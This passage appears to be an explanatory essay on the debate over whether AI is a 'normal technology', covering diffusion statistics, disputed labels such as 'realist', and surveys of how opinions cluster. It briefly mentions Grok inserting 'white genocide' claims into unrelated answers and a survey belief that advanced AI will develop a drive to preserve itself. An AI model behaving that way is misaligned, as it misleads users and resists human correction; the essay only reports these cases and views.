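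Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 percent suggests that the two sides disagree about the present partly because they count different things.

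They argued that AI can't overcome the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems by improving its own design, because those obstacles are outside the systems. This is plausible for drugs that need clinical trials, but less obviously so for software research inside an AI company. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did begin to improve itself. They also thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

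In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman agreed with much of the argument but worried about the word "normal". In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok spent about a day answering unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Zuckerman thought programmers could no longer trace a computer's odd behaviour to their own mistakes, as they once could. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that normal technologies can have unpredictable effects, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

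### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 the two teams and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*. Three of them had attended a workshop that July where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* team accepts that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were built and deployed within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world. The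 three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

All of them think alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems. They want independent audits and whistleblower protections, and they think rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. They also expected that in early 2029 humans would still do most work and AI would not yet be discovering new science independently.

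### Capability and diffusion in late 2026

AI capabilities have advanced quickly since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

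In mathematics, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025 (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, December 2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

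These results support the *AI 2027* team's expectation of rapid progress. They weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's secondary argument that AI research might slow down because researchers crowd around the same ideas. The joint forecast about new science also looks wrong by more than two years, at least for mathematics. In Khanna's case, people still chose the problem and checked the answer, so the word "independently" is open to some dispute, but both teams seem to have expected less than this.

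The results are much weaker evidence about high-stakes work. A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt hurts nobody, so mathematics is closer to AlphaZero's chess than to medicine. METR's measure also counts a model as capable of a task if it succeeds half the time, which a hospital could not accept.

The figures on diffusion are very different:

- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Use at work is rising gradually, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.
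- Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.
- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

So far, fast progress in capability has not meant fast change in most workplaces. Gallup's figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that counting everyone who has tried AI exaggerates how much people use it. McKinsey's figures support their claim that benefits lag behind use, although a flat share could hide growing profits at the companies already counted in it. The Census figures support the idea of gradual diffusion across the economy, but the high share among computing firms also fits the AI Futures Project's argument that some users will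 move much faster than the rest.

None of this decides between the two sides, because both expected gradual diffusion before strong AGI. The figures count most heavily against boosters who expected AI to transform the whole economy within a few years. The figures also can't confirm a prediction about decades, because ChatGPT is four years old and electricity took ten times as long to show up in the productivity statistics. A better test would be whether automated research at the AI companies runs into the outside obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

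### Their position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not retreated from their thesis. The essays listed in their *At a glance* include *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August. The first title is a firm prediction, while the "yet" in the second leaves room for the development they say would most threaten their thesis.

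Their fullest recent defence is about risk. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted their view of jobs, since unemployment was below 5 percent and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

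In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow diffusion offers no protection against attackers, who do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue instead that restrictions would gain little time. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas openly available AI models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also point out that software tools have been better than people at finding security flaws for years, and that these tools mainly helped defenders even though anyone could download them.

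But resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at organising this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They expect that if governments don't invest in resilience, policymakers will be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

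## Is it a position or a rhetorical stance?

Narayanan and Kapoor made claims that could turn out false. Many others whom guides call realists or pragmatists share no such set of claims, so the label may describe little more than how they come across. Christian Plantin's dictionary of argumentation, hosted by the French research agency CNRS, lists "realist" as part of a moderate speaker's image, along with calm and a willingness to compromise, whereas a radical is supposed to be an idealist.

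### The names

One of Long's readers on LessWrong complained that calling people "realists" or "pragmatists" prejudges the dispute in their favour. If Yudkowsky is right about extinction, he is the realist. The reader suggested the made-up word "mundane-ist" for someone who thinks AI is a mundane technology with much the same dangers as earlier ones, such as making powerful people more powerful.

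Long replied that he was still looking for a better term and had chosen the "least bad" ones. He wanted a name that was short, conveyed a focus on near-term harms and was unlikely to offend the people it described. "Realist" is short and inoffensive, but it doesn't convey that focus. Long was less careful about offending the other camps, which he described as "extreme pessimists" and "extreme optimists". Together, the three names make the realists sound like the sensible camp.

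In Long's defence, neutral words are hard to find in this debate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticise most of the usual vocabulary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Calling bias a "near term" issue can make people who work on it sound short-sighted, while "long term" flatters people who worry about extinction. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing software doesn't endanger the people police use it on. But "mundane-ist" does have one advantage over "realist", which is that plenty of people would reject the label because they don't think AI is mundane, whereas hardly anyone would deny being realistic.

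### The middle ground

In his joke about the technorealists, Kinsley accused them of assuming that the truth always lies between two opposing positions, a fallacy defined in the encyclopedia article *Argument to moderation*. Plantin gives the example of a politician who says a policy must be good because the far left and the far right both attack it. But both sides can attack a bad policy too.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The midpoint is about 50 percent, and anyone who believed that would be a doomer. The midpoint also depends on the most extreme estimates. If Yampolskiy had said 20 percent, it would be 10 percent. If people treated the midpoint as the sensible view, either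 side could move it by exaggerating.

Someone who is unsure whom to believe can reasonably choose an estimate between the two, but the choice should depend on the evidence. Someone who thinks LeCun is nine times as likely to be right as Yampolskiy should put the risk at about 10 percent (a tenth of 99 percent, plus nine tenths of zero), while someone who thinks the reverse should put it at about 89 percent. Both estimates are between the two experts', but they would justify very different policies.

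A moderate estimate doesn't always justify a moderate policy, either. A passenger who thinks a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing shouldn't compromise by flying half the way. Compromise makes more sense when partial measures work fairly well whichever side is right, and when people can correct their mistakes. Yglesias points out in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that an unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". This is a good argument for regulating a powerful technology without stopping it, and it doesn't depend on being between two camps, though it is weaker where nobody could correct a mistake.

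Most of Long's realists don't commit the fallacy. Mitchell and Gebru argue from what AI systems have done, and their arguments would be just as good if there were no doomers or boosters. The charge fits the companies in AFP's middle group better, because AFP attributes their caution to politics.

### More than one line

Another of Long's readers thought he had combined two separate questions: how dangerous existential risk is, and how much to worry about AI giving some people power over others. The reader thought that Bengio was fairly worried about both, while Yudkowsky was extremely worried about existential risk but fairly relaxed about power. Adding one typical booster and one typical realist from Long's list fills the other two corners:

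| | Less worried about AI and power | More worried about AI and power |
|---|---|---|
| **More worried about existential risk** | Yudkowsky | Bengio |
| **Less worried about existential risk** | Andreessen | Gebru |

None of the four is in the middle. Gebru would be next to Andreessen on a line that measured only worry about existential risk, though they agree about very little, and next to Bengio on one that measured only worry about power. The usual line from doomers to boosters runs down the left side of the table, so it leaves out the concern that matters most to her. Guides that use this line still have to place her somewhere, so they put her in the middle.

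Yudkowsky's place is open to dispute. A third reader thought he might be as worried about power as anyone else, but that his fear of extinction outweighed that worry. The reader who proposed the two questions conceded that Yudkowsky might have been a bad example.

Long replied that he wanted to explain the debate to smart friends and family, which is easier with fewer groups, though he accepted that he might be oversimplifying. His triangle also avoids part of the problem because it doesn't place the groups along a single line.

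Bristow and colleagues doubt that any small number of camps is enough to describe the debate. They wrote mainly about the supposed split between "Ethics", people who work on present harms such as bias, and "Alignment", people who fear losing control of AI. The stereotypes overlap, and people within each camp disagree. Both camps support many of the same regulations and think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. Some people fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, open-source developers and libertarians. Both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI include people on the political left and right.

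Bristow and colleagues list nine issues on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI companies' concentrated power is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models will be a significant risk. Even if every answer were yes or no, there would be 512 possible combinations. Three labels can summarise them only if people's answers tend to go together. Bristow and colleagues accept that some answers do, but argue that many people hold combinations that neither stereotype describes.

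Bristow and colleagues also worry that the labels could make the division worse. Political scientists have found that conflicts are more likely to escalate when people sort themselves into exclusive groups. They therefore value "surprising validators", people who say so when the other side is right. A third camp would not necessarily produce more of these people, since its members could become as loyal to it as doomers and boosters are to theirs.

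### A tribe or a worldview

Michel Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for journalists new to AI, sets out four criteria for a tribe. Its members:

- see AI as more than a new product or the subject of their day job
- share core beliefs and ways of framing AI
- feel camaraderie with others who share those beliefs
- share some infrastructure, such as annual events, funding or online forums.

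By these criteria, AI safety is a tribe, and so is the ethics and bias camp, in which Gebru is a leading figure. Justen also counts as tribes the accelerationists, whom a pro-Trump "Tech Right" has since absorbed, and the part of Trump's base that distrusts technology companies. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that its funder, Coefficient Giving, is a major player in the AI safety tribe.

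Justen considers "AI as normal technology" but leaves it out. The essay got a lot of attention, and other people now define their views by comparison with it, but nobody holds conferences, lobbies politicians or spends millions to build a community around it. Academic AI researchers don't qualify because they lack a shared, passionate ideology about AI's future. China hawks don't qualify because people use "beat China" to justify opposite policies. AI safety advocates use it to argue for strict controls on chip exports, while the Tech Right uses it to argue for selling chips freely.

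This puts Long's realists in different groups. Gebru belongs to a tribe, Kitchen and Lind are in a category that Justen thinks is too incoherent to be a tribe, and Mitchell would presumably count as an academic.

But people can share a position without organising around it. The technorealists were better organised than Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters, but their position was much vaguer. Justen's first criterion also makes it harder for people who think AI is a fairly ordinary technology to count as a tribe. Justen ends the guide by comparing the tribes to sports fans who cheer or jeer at each new model, and urges readers not to join one.

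Sigal Samuel of Vox treats the same thesis as a complete worldview. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Samuel compares reading doomers and "normalists" to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, found each story convincing on its own but had an oddly hard time considering both at once. A worldview in this sense consists of assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support one another, so a faulty one can be hard to notice.

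Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has all of these parts, from its assumptions about control to the value it places on resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, criticises them for announcing "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and then defending propositions anyway. If so, that is evidence that they hold a position, because a mere stance would have no propositions to defend.

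Yglesias describes a similar group, the "normalizers", but thinks they have much less in common. They all doubt that superintelligence is coming, but this doesn't amount to a shared worldview, because they otherwise disagree about AI in the same ways that people disagree about cryptocurrency and social media. Some worry about racist algorithms or monopolies, and others want to make money from startups or think that pessimism about technology holds society back.

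*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) also has a category for people who hold this belief. Its "replacement" doctrine holds that AI will automate a large share of human work without ending civilisation or fundamentally reshaping it. The other two doctrines are "dominance", in which the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI can overpower everyone else, and "extinction", in which humanity loses control. The paper adds that many experts hedge between the three.

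Samuel, Yglesias, and Amadori and colleagues all describe a recognisable belief about AI's future, but none puts it in the middle. Samuel treats normalists as one of two sides. In Amadori and colleagues' scheme, the dominance and extinction doctrines both involve AI with overwhelming power, and only the replacement doctrine rejects that idea.

### Do opinions cluster?

Surveys could show whether people really form three groups, but none of the available studies has found a distinct middle group like the one in the guides. The studies mostly find people with mixed views.

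Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found two sets of beliefs in their answers, and no third. The "controllable tool" beliefs are that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" beliefs are that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

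However, Field measured correlations between statements and didn't sort the experts into groups. The statements would still be correlated if experts were spread evenly along a scale from "tool" to "agent", with many in the middle. The spread of the answers suggests that many experts weren't at the ends. If half had strongly agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2. It was 1.19, which is only possible if fewer than 40 percent chose either extreme.

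Many of the experts also held views that don't fit neatly into either set. While 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. So at least 20 percent agreed with both, a coherent view close to what Mitchell told Nordell. But Field didn't test whether these people agreed on anything else, and with a response rate of about 10 percent, the experts who replied may not be typical.

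*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning behind them, from what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 (8 percent) were neutral. The neutral share was 15 percent for jobs and 34 percent for human relationships, so the size of the middle depended heavily on the subject. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes research with a similar result, in which experts' ratings of AI ranged from very positive to very negative depending on the scenario.

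Few conclusions were neutral, but the guests could still have included many realists. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was one of the most common optimistic arguments. Someone who believes this and worries about disinformation is one of Long's realists, but this study would count them as an optimist about existential risk. Some guests also reached both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

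Koçak and colleagues also looked for the source of each disagreement. For existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts or what causes what, and only 11 percent were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone could hold an intermediate view on either question, and future evidence could prove them right. That would make the intermediate view a real position, though speakers often leave their values unstated and the language models had to infer them.

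People often feel both hopeful and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents agreed that they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent that they were worried about the risks, so at least 47 percent must have felt both. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, also found mixed opinions, and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

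The mixed group looks smaller when people have to choose one answer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, down from 45 percent in 2021. The wording changed slightly after 2021, but most of the fall came later, from 46 percent in December 2022 to 36 percent in August 2023, while the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who choose the mixed answer may feel strongly both ways or hardly care, so the answer doesn't identify a group with shared beliefs.

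Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) also looked for groups directly in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, which applied latent class analysis to an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 US adults. This method assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A program finds the group sizes and answer patterns that best fit the data, but the researchers choose the number of groups.

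Rafe and colleagues divided adults into four groups and named the largest, with 43 percent, the "Concerned Pragmatists". Its members were typically "very concerned" about all six harms in the survey, including bias, impersonation and job loss, which makes them less of a middle camp than they first appear. About 68 percent distrusted AI to make important decisions, and 65 percent thought regulation had not gone far enough, compared with 67 percent in the "Extreme Alarm" group, whose members were typically "extremely concerned". A third group was typically "somewhat concerned", while the smallest gave scattered answers and was the most excited about AI.

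The first three groups could be degrees of the same worry. Rafe and colleagues argue that they are different kinds of people, but their measure of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried. They stopped at four because further improvements were smaller and one of five groups would have contained only 1.5 percent of adults. The assumption about answers within a group also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, which they attribute to the questions sharing an answer scale. If some people tend to choose stronger answers whatever the harm, the method could split a single scale into separate groups. None of the nine questions was about extinction, so the Concerned Pragmatists may include many doomers.

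*Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, used the same method on 2,700 US adults but asked about benefits as well as risks. Rafe and colleagues report that this 2020 survey produced five groups: negative (33 percent), ambivalent (29 percent), tepid (24 percent), ambiguous (8 percent) and indifferent (7 percent). There was no purely positive group. Most people were neither clearly for nor clearly against AI, but they fell into four groups whose names suggest that some had strong feelings both ways while others had hardly any.
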